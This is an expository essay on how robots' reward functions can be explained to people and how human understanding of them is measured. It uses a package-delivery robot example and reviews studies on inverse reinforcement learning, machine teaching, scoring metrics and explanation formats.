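# Explaining Reward Functions to People: Teaching by Example and Measuring Understanding

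## Reward functions and why people need to understand them

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each thing an agent does. The agent, which may be a robot, a self-driving car or a program, acts to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible, so the numbers shape its behaviour. For example, a car whose reward function heavily penalises getting close to other vehicles will brake and merge behind them, while the same car with a light penalty will speed up and cut in.

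Passengers, co-workers and safety engineers all have reason to want to know which kind of car they are dealing with. Explaining reward functions is a small research area between robotics, machine learning and the psychology of teaching. An explanation can state the reward function outright, or it can show examples of behaviour chosen so that a person can work out the reward function from them.

### A robot that delivers packages

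A toy example from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) can introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot must carry a package across a grid of squares to a destination. Some squares are muddy, and one has a charging station. Entering mud is worth −3, recharging is worth 3.5, and every action is worth −1.

Researchers model such a world as a Markov decision process. A *state* records everything that matters at one moment: where the robot is, where the mud is, and whether the robot has recharged. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one square left. A transition function determines the next state from only the present state and action, regardless of how the robot got there (this is what "Markov" means). The model also has a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor, which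 can make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The calculations below leave out discounting.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for what to do in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the robot follows its policy from start to finish. A policy is optimal if no other policy would earn a larger total reward.

The reward itself is linear, which means that it is a weighted sum:

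R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

Here φ (phi) is a list of *features*, the aspects of the situation that the reward depends on. The delivery robot's features are entering mud, recharging the battery and taking an action. Each is 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The *weights* w are how much each feature adds to the reward, so w = (−3, 3.5, −1). Because the weights are the same at every step, multiplying the number of times each feature occurs by its weight and adding the results gives the total reward for a trajectory.

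For example, a map might have a straight route that takes six actions and crosses one patch of mud. Going around the mud adds two actions, visiting the charging station adds another two, and the robot can recharge only once.

| Route | Actions | Mud | Recharges | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the mud | 6 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Round the mud | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Through the mud, with a stop to recharge | 8 | 1 | 1 | −7.5 |
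| Round the mud, with a stop to recharge | 10 | 0 | 1 | −6.5 |

The longest route has the highest total reward. If the station were far enough away that visiting it added four actions, the stop would lose more reward than it gained (4 against 3.5), and the robot would go around the mud without stopping at the station. The weights are the same on both maps. Lee and colleagues use the word *domain* for a group of maps that share a reward function. Because the maps share it, a person can apply what they learn on one map to another.

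Doubling every weight, to (−6, 7, −2), doubles every total in the table and leaves their order unchanged. Any positive multiplier c also preserves the order, because if w · μ ≥ w · μ′ for the feature counts μ and μ′ of two trajectories, then cw · μ ≥ cw · μ′. The robot would behave identically under all of these weights, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it. Its behaviour can reveal a ratio between weights, for instance that one patch of mud is as bad as three actions, but only to within a range. If the robot takes a detour of two extra actions to avoid one patch but does not take a detour of four, an observer can conclude that a patch is between two and four times as bad as an action.

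Since the scale is arbitrary, Lee and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which turns (−3, 3.5, −1) into roughly (−0.64, 0.74, −0.21). This convention also excludes the case in which all weights are zero, where every trajectory is equally good and any behaviour is therefore optimal.

### Where a reward function comes from

Designers often write the reward function directly. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, thinks people are very bad at this, and cites King Midas as one of many stories about wishes that came true exactly as worded. Most drivers, for example, manage to balance speed against safety, but few could put a number on the tradeoff.

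The alternative is to let the machine learn the reward function from people. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined one way to do this. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes behaviour that somebody presumably chose well and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be best, whereas ordinary planning starts from the reward function and works out the best behaviour. If a person steers the delivery robot round the mud, and the detour takes two extra actions, the robot can infer that the person considers mud at least as bad as two extra actions.

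Preferences carry similar information. A person who prefers the eight-action trip round the mud to the six-action trip through it tells the robot much the same thing without steering it. Dragan also counts physical corrections and orders as evidence about what a person wants, along with the reward function a designer tried to write down, which a robot doesn't have to take literally.

A learned reward can still differ from the one people had in mind, for several reasons. One is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. This is harmless when the rewards differ only by a multiplication of the weights, but it matters when demonstrations on dry streets are consistent with any weight on mud. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.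 For some purposes this is not a problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that learns from an expert's demonstrations, and proved that its policy performs close to the expert's when judged by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. But their guarantee applies to the task the expert demonstrated, and it is less clear how much it helps when the robot meets a kind of terrain the expert never crossed.

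The other problem is the assumption that people behave well under their own reward. Dragan describes people who take an object from a robot in whatever way is most comfortable at the time, then have to twist an arm or change their grip to put it down. A learner that assumed they had planned carefully would infer the wrong reward from that choice. Even flawless behaviour can mislead a learner. In another of Dragan's examples, two places have equally high reward, and an expert goes straight to the nearer one. A robot watching the expert has trouble inferring that the other place is just as good, which someone trying to teach would have shown by visiting both.

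### The same inference with the roles exchanged

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine infers a person's reward function from what the person does. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reversed these roles, so that the machine already has a reward function and a person infers it from what the machine does. Most methods for explaining rewards by example are based on this reversal.

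Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. It brakes hard and merges behind another car because its reward function gives safety far more weight than efficiency. A passenger who knows this expects the braking, while one who doesn't is frightened by it. Huang and colleagues want people to have an implicit, qualitative grasp of the trade-offs the car makes, which is a much more modest aim than knowing the weights. People don't need to write down the equation, or even give the correct reward for a single manoeuvre.

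Passengers would learn some of this anyway, given enough rides, but many rides provide almost no evidence. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit, whereas a single merge in front of another vehicle would distinguish them. It therefore makes sense to choose the examples, and doing so systematically is called *machine teaching*. The teacher assumes a model of how the learner learns and looks for the examples that will best lead such a learner to the target. An example that the machine shows for this purpose is a *demonstration*.

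### Predicting the machine and correcting it

One purpose of an explanation is to let people predict what a machine will do in situations where they have not seen it operate. Lee and colleagues mention an engineer who has to certify a delivery robot's navigation for all the terrain it might meet, and a new robot vacuum owner who wonders how much clutter to pick up off the floor. Both take the reward function as given.

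Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a different purpose, which is to help a person teach a machine its reward. The two work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the machine is still learning it. The person could teach it faster if they could see the gaps in its understanding. Without help, they would have to keep track throughout the interaction of what the machine has and has not learned, and Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can always do this.

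The two purposes overlap, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving the other. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a weight of −1 for mud where its owner wanted −3, and has the other two weights right. On dry maps it does exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can predict every move. The fault shows only when there is mud on the straight route and a detour takes two extra actions. The robot then drives through the mud, because its learned reward function subtracts 1 for the mud and would subtract 2 for the detour. To find the fault beforehand, the owner needs to know something about the mud weight specifically and compare it with what they want.

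### The trouble with a list of weights

A machine could explain its reward function by displaying its weights. This is easy enough with three features, and Sanneman and Shah describe it as perhaps the most direct and complete way to convey a reward. They also list reasons why it may fail. A person may be unable to keep many features in mind at once. The features may mean nothing to a person, as tends to happen when a neural network has learned them. And a person who understands every feature and weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

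I think the last of these is the deepest, because it survives even in the toy example.

To find the best route in the table from the weights (−3, 3.5, −1), a person has to think of the four routes, count the features on each and compare the totals, then do it again when the charging station moves. Each additional patch of mud or charging station can double the number of combinations. Lee and colleagues make the same point about planning, and add that some features, such as aggressiveness in driving, are hard to define. They cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

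### How people read goals from behaviour

Teaching by demonstration works only if people infer something like a reward from what they see. Psychologists have evidence that people do this when they watch each other or quite simple moving figures.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed participants animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the ratings with models that apply Bayes' rule to a model of planning:

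P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is high when the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal, with some allowance for error. The second is how plausible the goal was before the actions were observed.

Across 99 animations, the best of these models, which allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A simple heuristic that went by the agent's latest movements reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for the model. The two disagree in a minority of cases, which are more informative. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B. When the agent walked round the wall instead, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An agent going to B would have used the gap, but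 the heuristic missed this because it ignored the earlier part of the path. People were apparently comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if it had wanted something else. A viewer has to make much the same comparison to learn anything from a robot's detour round mud.

Liu and Spelke (2016) summarise research according to which five-year-olds already assume that agents plan their actions to get the most reward for the least cost, though they consider the origins of this capacity an open question. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had earlier used an inferred goal to predict what an agent would do in a new situation. Huang and colleagues want a car's passengers to make the same kind of prediction.

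In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger reviews the proposal that people's everyday reasoning about other minds is a form of IRL. He finds that it captures core inferences, but that desires have more structure than a number attached to each state of the world. Someone may like coffee only after a meal, or like it with sugar but care for neither alone. An observer also cannot tell from actions alone how many separate rewards and costs are involved. Because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as desires, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled how people infer beliefs, desires and percepts together in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. A robot that drives into mud may have a reward function that penalises mud only slightly, or it may have failed to detect the mud. The teaching studies mostly avoid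 this problem by giving the robot full knowledge of the map.

Picking one of three marked goals is also quite different from estimating how a robot weighs mud against time. The 2009 participants had been told that they were watching intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, so they did not have to work out whether there was one. People do not always look for a goal when they watch a robot. In user studies reported in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), participants watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's route on new maps. Two coders sorted 47 of the participants' comments by the kind of learning they described. The coders classed 25 and 27 comments respectively as reasoning about rewards, and 7 and 9 as imitation, in which a participant memorised patterns of movement and matched them to the new map. The rest were unclear.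 The tutorial had told participants that the robot earned rewards for particular events, which may well have increased the number of comments classed as reasoning about rewards.

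## Measuring whether a person understands a reward

A researcher who looks only at how well people predict a robot's route can misjudge their understanding in two ways. A person who has memorised the robot's movements may predict its route correctly on a map that looks like the ones in the lesson, without understanding the reward. Another person may know exactly what the robot is rewarded for and still predict the wrong route because they miscounted the squares.

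Early studies measured understanding in different ways. Sanneman and Shah list experiments in which participants picked out an agent's optimal trajectory, predicted its actions, described its method in their own words, or rated how helpful an explanation had been. They found no standard way to assess whether someone understands a reward, so in 2021 they proposed using four assessments together and comparing the results. Their proposal was for linear reward functions and included no data.

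### Questions about features

In the *free response* assessment, participants say in their own words which factors they think the robot considers and how important each one is. Coders turn the answer into two sets: F_H, the features the person mentioned, and W_H, the pairwise rankings of their weights, such as "recharging counts for more than mud". The robot's actual reward function supplies the matching sets F_R and W_R. The score is the number of items the two sides share, divided by the number of different items on both sides together:

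FR = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|

The delivery robot's three features, ranked by the size of their weights, form three pairs (recharging over mud, recharging over actions, mud over actions). The features and pairs together make six items to get right. A participant who mentions only mud and recharging, and ranks that pair correctly, gets three of the six and scores 3/6. If the participant also thinks that the robot avoids walls, the score drops to 3/7, because the false feature adds an item to the total. Ranking walls against mud and recharging would add two more false items and lower the score to 3/9.

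Quite different states of knowledge can produce the same number. Someone who names all three features but ranks none of them also scores 3/6.

Answers to open questions are laborious to code, but researchers have used them to compare how well different explanations work. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, and the researchers scored their mental models of the agent. Participants saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent attends to, bars for the types of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only the combination produced a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

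*Feature sub-selection* gives participants a list of real and decoy features. They tick the ones they think matter and give each a relative weight. The formula is the same as for free response. Unlike free response, this method does not require a coder's judgement or depend on how much a participant feels like writing, but the list may suggest features that participants would not have thought of themselves.

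Participants supply weights here, but the score uses only their order. Someone who thinks mud is worth −1.2, when its true weight is −3, still ranks it between recharging and actions and scores 6/6. This person would expect the robot to drive through a patch of mud to save two actions, but the robot would go around it.

Negative weights cause another difficulty. Sanneman and Shah write a ranking as w_A > w_B, but they ask participants how *important* each factor is. Mud (−3) is more important to the delivery robot than a single action (−1), even though −1 is the greater number. A later version of the measure, in Sanneman, Tucker and Shah's *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), fits the question better because it compares the magnitudes of the weights. But magnitudes have no sign, so a participant who believed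 that the robot earned 3 for entering mud, and that the robot sought mud out, could also score 6/6. Researchers who rank by importance need to ask separately whether each feature is good or bad.

### Questions about behaviour

The other two assessments leave the features out and ask what the robot would do. In *preference elicitation*, participants see several trajectories at a time and choose the best. If q_H is the set of a person's answers and q_R the set of correct ones, the score is the share they got right:

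PE = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

A participant who guesses between two trajectories will be right half the time, so a score of 0.5 on such questions is no evidence of understanding. The score also depends a good deal on which trajectories are compared. The person who thinks mud is worth −1.2 would value the straight route in the earlier table at −7.2 and the plain detour at −8, and would wrongly choose the straight route. The same person would answer correctly if the choice were between the straight route and the detour with a stop to recharge (−6.5). Sanneman and Shah plan to use a method by Bıyık and colleagues that selects the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the weights.

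People can also answer wrongly because of how a question is worded, even when they understand the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied people's choices between pieces of behaviour in a task with a known reward function. Training people to judge by a particular rule brought their choices close to that rule. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted their choices, though the effect was significant only for a rule based on partial return, the reward collected within the piece of behaviour shown. A participant may interpret "Which is best?" differently from the researcher, who could easily mistake the difference for a failure to understand the robot.

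The last assessment, *best demonstration*, asks participants to produce the trajectory that they think is optimal. Here they have to find a good route for themselves, whereas in preference elicitation they only have to recognise one. Write R* for the reward of the truly optimal trajectory and R_H for the reward of the person's trajectory, both under the robot's own reward function. The difference R* − R_H is the *regret*, the amount of reward the person's answer gives up. Sanneman and Shah's score is

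BD = 1 − (R* − R_H) / R*

They divide regret by R* to put it on the same scale as the other scores, so that the scores can be added, and subtract the result from 1 so that higher means better. The feature score adds free response and feature sub-selection, F = FR + FS. The policy score adds preference elicitation and best demonstration, P = PE + BD. The overall score is C = F + P, so each assessment is meant to count for a quarter of it.

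### Negative totals break the best-demonstration score

The formula works when rewards are positive. If the best trajectory earns 10 and the person's earns 8, the score is 0.8. But if the best trajectory earns −10 and the person's earns −12, the regret is again 2. Dividing it by −10 gives −0.2, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 1.2. The worse answer therefore scores higher than a perfect one, which scores 1. Sanneman and Shah do not mention this problem, which also affects P and C because both include BD.

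Negative totals are common. A robot that loses a little reward with each action will have a negative total unless it gains enough reward along the way to offset the loss, and all four of the delivery robot's routes have negative totals. An optimal total of zero is also a problem, because the formula divides by it.

The expression simplifies to R_H / R*. Roboticists who study how well machines learn rewards from people call this ratio "relative reward". Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) note in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that the ratio must be inverted when rewards are negative and normalised when they can have either sign. Inverting it in the example gives 10/12, or 0.83.

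Sanneman, Tucker and Shah use a version that avoids the problem, though they do not say that this is why they changed it. They divide by the distance between the best trajectory and the worst possible one, whose reward is R⁻:

BD = 1 − (R* − R_H) / (R* − R⁻)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the signs. The table shows these measures for the delivery robot, treating its four routes as the only possible answers. The figures are worked examples, not results from a study.

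| Person's answer | Reward | 2021 score | 2023 score | Regret | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the mud, with a stop to recharge | −6.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Through the mud, with a stop to recharge | −7.5 | 1.15 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| Round the mud | −8 | 1.23 | 0.4 | 1.5 | No |
| Straight through the mud | −9 | 1.38 | 0.0 | 2.5 | No |

The 2021 score puts the answers in exactly the wrong order.

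The 2023 score also has a weakness, because it depends on how bad an answer could have been. If participants could draw any path, including one that wandered until the total reached −50, driving straight through the mud would score 0.94 instead of 0, even though the answer and the robot are the same. Sanneman and colleagues assume a task of limited length so that there is a worst trajectory to calculate, but a high limit will push the scores of most sensible answers close to 1.

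Plain regret has neither fault. It is zero for a perfect answer and positive for any other, and researchers don't need to know the worst trajectory to calculate it. However, doubling all the weights doubles the regret without changing the robot's behaviour, so researchers can compare regrets from two domains only if they have fixed the scale of the weights. Under Lee and colleagues' convention for that scale, the regret of 2.5 in the last row becomes about 0.53.

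Researchers can also record whether the person's trajectory was optimal. This yes/no measure, "optimal response", is unaffected by scale and sign and is easy to explain. It does not distinguish a near miss from a bad mistake, as the last three rows show, but this is sometimes an advantage. Suppose a participant has concluded that the delivery robot always recharges, and meets a map where the stop adds four actions. Their answer loses four and gains 3.5, for a regret of only 0.5. That is smaller than the regret for any other mistake in the table, yet the person has missed the basic fact that the robot trades recharging against time. Researchers can report both measures without collecting more data, since the same answer supplies both.

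### Knowledge without planning, and planning without knowledge

A person with a good feature score may still make poor predictions, because they may know the weights but be unable to plan with them. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes a similar problem in testing learned reward functions. Engineers often train a policy on the learned function and measure how well the policy does, but a poor result may mean only that the training failed. Preference elicitation reduces this problem with people, because they compare routes they are given instead of planning their own.

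A person can also give a perfect demonstration without understanding the reward. The participant who thinks that the robot always recharges would do so on the original map, where recharging happens to be worth it. So would someone who copied the shape of a demonstrated route without knowing why the robot took it. A perfect demonstration on one map is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and weaker still if the map has so few routes that a guess could succeed.

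Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that the two kinds of measure can differ widely even when the planning is flawless. They studied robots that estimate a person's weights, but the geometry is the same when a person estimates a robot's. In one of their examples, a robot must plan a smooth path to a goal. The path's length and jerkiness count equally, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally far from the truth, but on the first task the first estimate leads to a regret of 0.08 and the second to 0.52. When the goal moves, the first leads to a regret of 0.17 and the second to none.

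They also prove that, unless an estimate matches the true weights exactly, there is no upper limit on the regret it may cause, however close it is. Likewise, near-optimal behaviour on one task guarantees nothing about behaviour on another. This is because small changes in the weights often make no difference to the best route, but past some threshold the route changes. If the way round the mud takes two extra actions, someone who believes that mud is worth −2.1 will still correctly go round it, but someone who believes that it is worth −1.9 will wrongly go through it.

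Worst cases might be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations with random weights in three settings: a mobile robot, a simulated car, and an arm serving drinks. They measured how close two sets of weights were by the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, which ignores scale. This measure's correlation with relative reward averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. Relative reward on one task correlated with relative reward on another at 0.44 for the mobile robot, 0.48 for the car, and 0.80 for the arm. Real learners' mistakes are not random, so these numbers may not apply to people. Still, a single test map seems a poor basis for any conclusion. Using several maps helps, provided that they differ in what they require of the learner (some are predictably harder than others). Finding out what people remember would require a test some days after the lesson.

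### Checking the measures themselves

Each of these scores is based on someone's idea of what understanding is. To find out whether they measure anything in common, researchers have to use several of them on the same people. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah note that few measures of how well people understand AI systems have been tested this way.

*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) is the main attempt to measure people's understanding of reward functions. "Reward alignment" means the similarity between a person's reward function and a machine's. The same metrics can be used to check what a machine has learned from a person or what a person has learned about a machine. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes an experiment that applied factor analysis to people's results on four such metrics. Factor analysis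 is a statistical method for finding a few underlying components that could explain why some scores rise and fall together.

The analysis found two components, feature alignment (the similarity of the features and weights) and policy alignment (the similarity of the resulting behaviour). This matches the division between F and P that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021, which is reassuring because the measures could instead have all captured one general ability or been unrelated. The policy measures had weaker loadings, so they were less closely tied to the underlying component. Sanneman and colleagues think this is because participants also have to turn a reward into a plan.

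If there are two components, the overall score C is hard to interpret. A participant who knows the weights but cannot plan could get the same total as one who plans well from a half-right idea of the reward, though they would need different help. It therefore seems better to report F and P separately. A factor analysis cannot show which measure is more useful in practice. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's scores with how well they later supervise, correct or work alongside the robot.

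Another way to check a measure is to make an explanation worse on purpose and see whether the score falls. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah's experiments allow this check. The researchers showed participants a heat map that divided a 5×5 grid into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, and others used groupings that had little to do with the reward, such as vertical strips. The researchers calculated each map's *distortion*, which is the average squared error of the best possible predictions of each square's reward from its region. Participants then ranked a set of features by importance and drew what they thought was the best path.

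The analysis covered 45 people and two grids. In one grid, reward fell steadily with distance from a single best square, and in the other the rewards were random. The feature-ranking score correlated with distortion at −0.97 on the first grid and −0.83 on the second, and the best-demonstration score at −0.63 and −0.68. Both scores tended to be lower for worse explanations. The correlation was stronger for the ranking score, which is partly to be expected because a heat map of rewards comes close to displaying the ranking.

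A second experiment, with 45 people in the analysis, tied the reward to colours instead of places. The correlations for feature ranking shrank to −0.47 and −0.40, and those for best demonstration were no longer significant. The researchers suggest that the correlations weakened because some participants found the best path by luck even when the explanation told them nothing, and because people now had to read colour values off one picture and apply them in another. One would expect both problems in a test that depends on planning a route.

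The ranking measure also needs caution, at least when there are few features. It uses the same shared-over-total formula but counts only the rankings. With three features, a person who swaps one neighbouring pair shares two of four different rankings and scores 0.5. Someone who ordered the features at random would score 0.4 on average, so the measure barely separates a small mistake from complete ignorance.

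A more recent measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, uses neither weights nor route planning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to help engineers check whether a reward function captures what a person wants. It compares how the person ranks sets of possible behaviour with how the reward function ranks them. A teacher could presumably use the same comparison to test a learner instead of the reward function, by asking the learner to rank behaviour as the robot would. The result would not show why the learner ranked it that way.

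### What people say about their own understanding

Studies of explanations usually also ask participants how confident they are, how hard they had to think, and whether they feel they understand the robot. These self-reports describe the person's experience and can't be checked against a correct answer the way a predicted route can.

Confidence is informative when compared with a test result. A passenger who is confident but wrong about how a car will merge probably won't keep watching it, while one who is unsure may. Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a set of six rating questions that people answer after a task. Sanneman and colleagues define the workload it measures as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. They also asked seven questions about the quality of the explanation, adapted from a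 scale for how smoothly a human-robot team works together.

These answers shouldn't be part of a score for understanding, because effort and understanding can rise together. In Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), giving people the reward function directly was an effective way to help them understand it, however many features it had. But full or nearly full information about the reward was also associated with a higher workload, so a researcher who treated low effort as a sign of success would have underrated an explanation that worked. High effort doesn't indicate success either, because reward functions with more features brought both higher workload and worse understanding in the same study.

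How much people like a machine is an even less direct measure of whether they understand it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners. The team's final score was a worse predictor of which partners people preferred than more obscure properties of the AI, such as the diversity of its actions. The study did not test whether players understood their partners' goals, but if preferences are only loosely related to the team's results, there is little reason to expect them to be a good measure of understanding.

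Self-reports are still useful. Few people will willingly read an explanation that exhausts them, and only they can say how tiring it was. There is also some reason to trust a questionnaire when its results agree with other evidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation and measured their objective and subjective effects separately. It proposes a questionnaire on explainability whose results correlate with measures of how people and agents work as a team. Even with a correlation across a group, an individual can feel well informed and be wrong about the reward.

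## Forms of explanation and how they compare

In a 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah sort explanations of a reward function into six forms. Three are *feature-space* explanations, which state features and their weights. They give the complete list, a subset of it, or an abstraction that merges several features into one. The other three are *policy-space* explanations, which present the robot's behaviour or its expected reward. They give the best and worst trajectories, a summary of important states, or a breakdown of expected reward by component.

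### Stating the features

The complete list of the delivery robot's rewards is −3 for entering mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for each action. A patient person can use this list to work out the best route on any map, which the other forms of explanation don't guarantee.

Explaining only a subset of the weights saves effort, but someone has to decide which ones to leave out. Keeping only the largest would be a mistake here, because the weight on each action is the smallest but applies far more often than the others. On the robot's best route, ten actions contribute −10 to the total, while recharging contributes 3.5 and mud contributes nothing. A person who knew only about mud and recharging would expect the robot to cross the whole map to recharge. Leaving out the recharging weight, however, does no harm on maps without a charging station. The quality of a subset therefore depends on the maps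 a person will see as well as on the weights.

With only three features, there is little to merge, so suppose the robot also loses 2.8 for entering sand and 3.2 for entering gravel. An abstraction could replace mud, sand and gravel with "bad ground" at −3. People would have to remember three numbers instead of five, and an error of at most 0.2 per patch would rarely change the best route. But merging mud with wet grass, which is at −0.5, would give an average of −1.75, and people would wrongly expect the robot to drive through mud to save two actions.

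### Showing behaviour

The best of the robot's four routes goes around the mud and stops to recharge, for a total of −6.5. The worst goes straight through the mud without recharging, for −9. Seeing the two together suggests that mud is bad and recharging is good, but the routes differ in both respects. Someone who thought that mud was harmless and recharging was worth 5 would also prefer the first route to the second. To discover the mistake, they would have to imagine an unseen route that goes through the mud and stops to recharge, and ask why the robot did not take it.

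Whole trajectories also contain many uneventful steps. Amir and Amir (2018) designed an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS to pick out the moments that matter. It relies on the *action value* Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

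HIGHLIGHTS shows the states with the largest gaps, along with some of what happens before and after each one.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving along a dry route with a patch of mud beside it. Its best action is to drive on, and its worst is to turn into the mud, which reduces the total reward by 3 for the mud and 2 for the extra actions, so the gap is 5. On open ground, the worst action is to move away from the destination, which wastes two actions, so the gap is 2. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore show the robot passing the mud. Next to the charging station, the gap is usually also 2, because a robot that moves the wrong way can turn round and still recharge. A short summary might never show the robot recharging, even though recharging has the largest weight.

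The gap measures how bad a mistake would be, not how much a choice reveals about the weights. An observer learns a good deal from the robot's decision to spend two extra actions going round the mud because the decision is fairly close, but the rule doesn't rank a state higher for being close.

*Reward decomposition* explains a single decision in more detail. It splits each action value into one part for each component c of the reward:

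Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the delivery robot is about to reach the mud and can still recharge later whichever way it goes. The table shows its two sensible moves.

| Next move | Mud | Recharging | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn aside | 0 | 3.5 | −10 | −6.5 |
| Drive straight on | −3 | 3.5 | −8 | −7.5 |

The recharging values are equal, so recharging doesn't affect this decision. Turning aside loses 2 in actions and saves 3 in mud. A person can see this trade-off without planning, because the robot has already done it. But these figures apply only to one decision on one map, and they don't give the weights. A value of −10 for actions could be ten actions at −1 or five at −2, and the person would have to count the actions to tell.

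### Describing the alternative the robot rejected

Decomposed values leave the person to decide which actions to compare. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) designed a robot that chooses the comparison itself and puts it into words. The robot drives through a building and tries to limit its travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, which depends on whether the areas it crosses are public, semi-private or private. It describes an alternative plan that would improve one of these and says by how much, then says what would get worse and that the gain isn't worth the loss. For example, it rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions.

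To find an alternative, the planner requires a minimum improvement in one objective at a time, then plans again with very little weight on that objective and the usual weights on the others. The resulting plan is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another. If the planner required at least two fewer actions from the delivery robot, three routes would qualify. The best of them on mud and recharging goes through the mud and stops to recharge. The robot would explain that this route saves two actions but that the saving isn't worth crossing a patch of mud. Its chosen route already avoids all the mud and includes a recharge, so it needs no other alternatives.

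This comparison is easier to interpret than the one between the best and worst routes, because recharging is the same on both sides and only mud and the number of actions differ. It still gives only a lower limit for mud, since the person cannot tell whether the robot would accept a detour of four actions.

Sukkerd and colleagues also deal with features that have no natural unit. A sum of intrusiveness penalties would mean nothing to most people, so the robot reports how many places it expects to pass through without intruding and in how many it expects to be "somewhat intrusive". This works only if a designer has already described each objective in familiar terms.

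In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, participants had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one available for a user's preferences. Encouragingly, the explanations significantly improved both their accuracy and their confidence. The task is close to what an owner has to do when checking whether a robot has learned the right reward.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested reward decomposition on people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map at each of 14 decision points. The agent gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its friends. The researchers divided these points into six types and trained a separate neural network to predict the future reward of each type. The agent chose the action with the highest total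 predicted reward, and participants saw one bar per reward type for each possible action.

To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one thing in the game, for instance by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much a prediction changed. Larger changes appeared as brighter colours on the map. The maps show what the agent's predictions depend on, which differs from what earns it reward. Saliency maps are not among Sanneman and Shah's six forms.

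At each decision point, participants first predicted the agent's action, then saw what it did and, except in the control group, an explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Bars may still help without maps, since participants who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). All these p-values may be somewhat too low, because the researchers assigned treatments to whole laboratory sessions but analysed the participants as if they were independent.

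People also learned different things from the bars and the maps. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars, though only about half of all participants had. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 participants who mentioned this had seen the maps.

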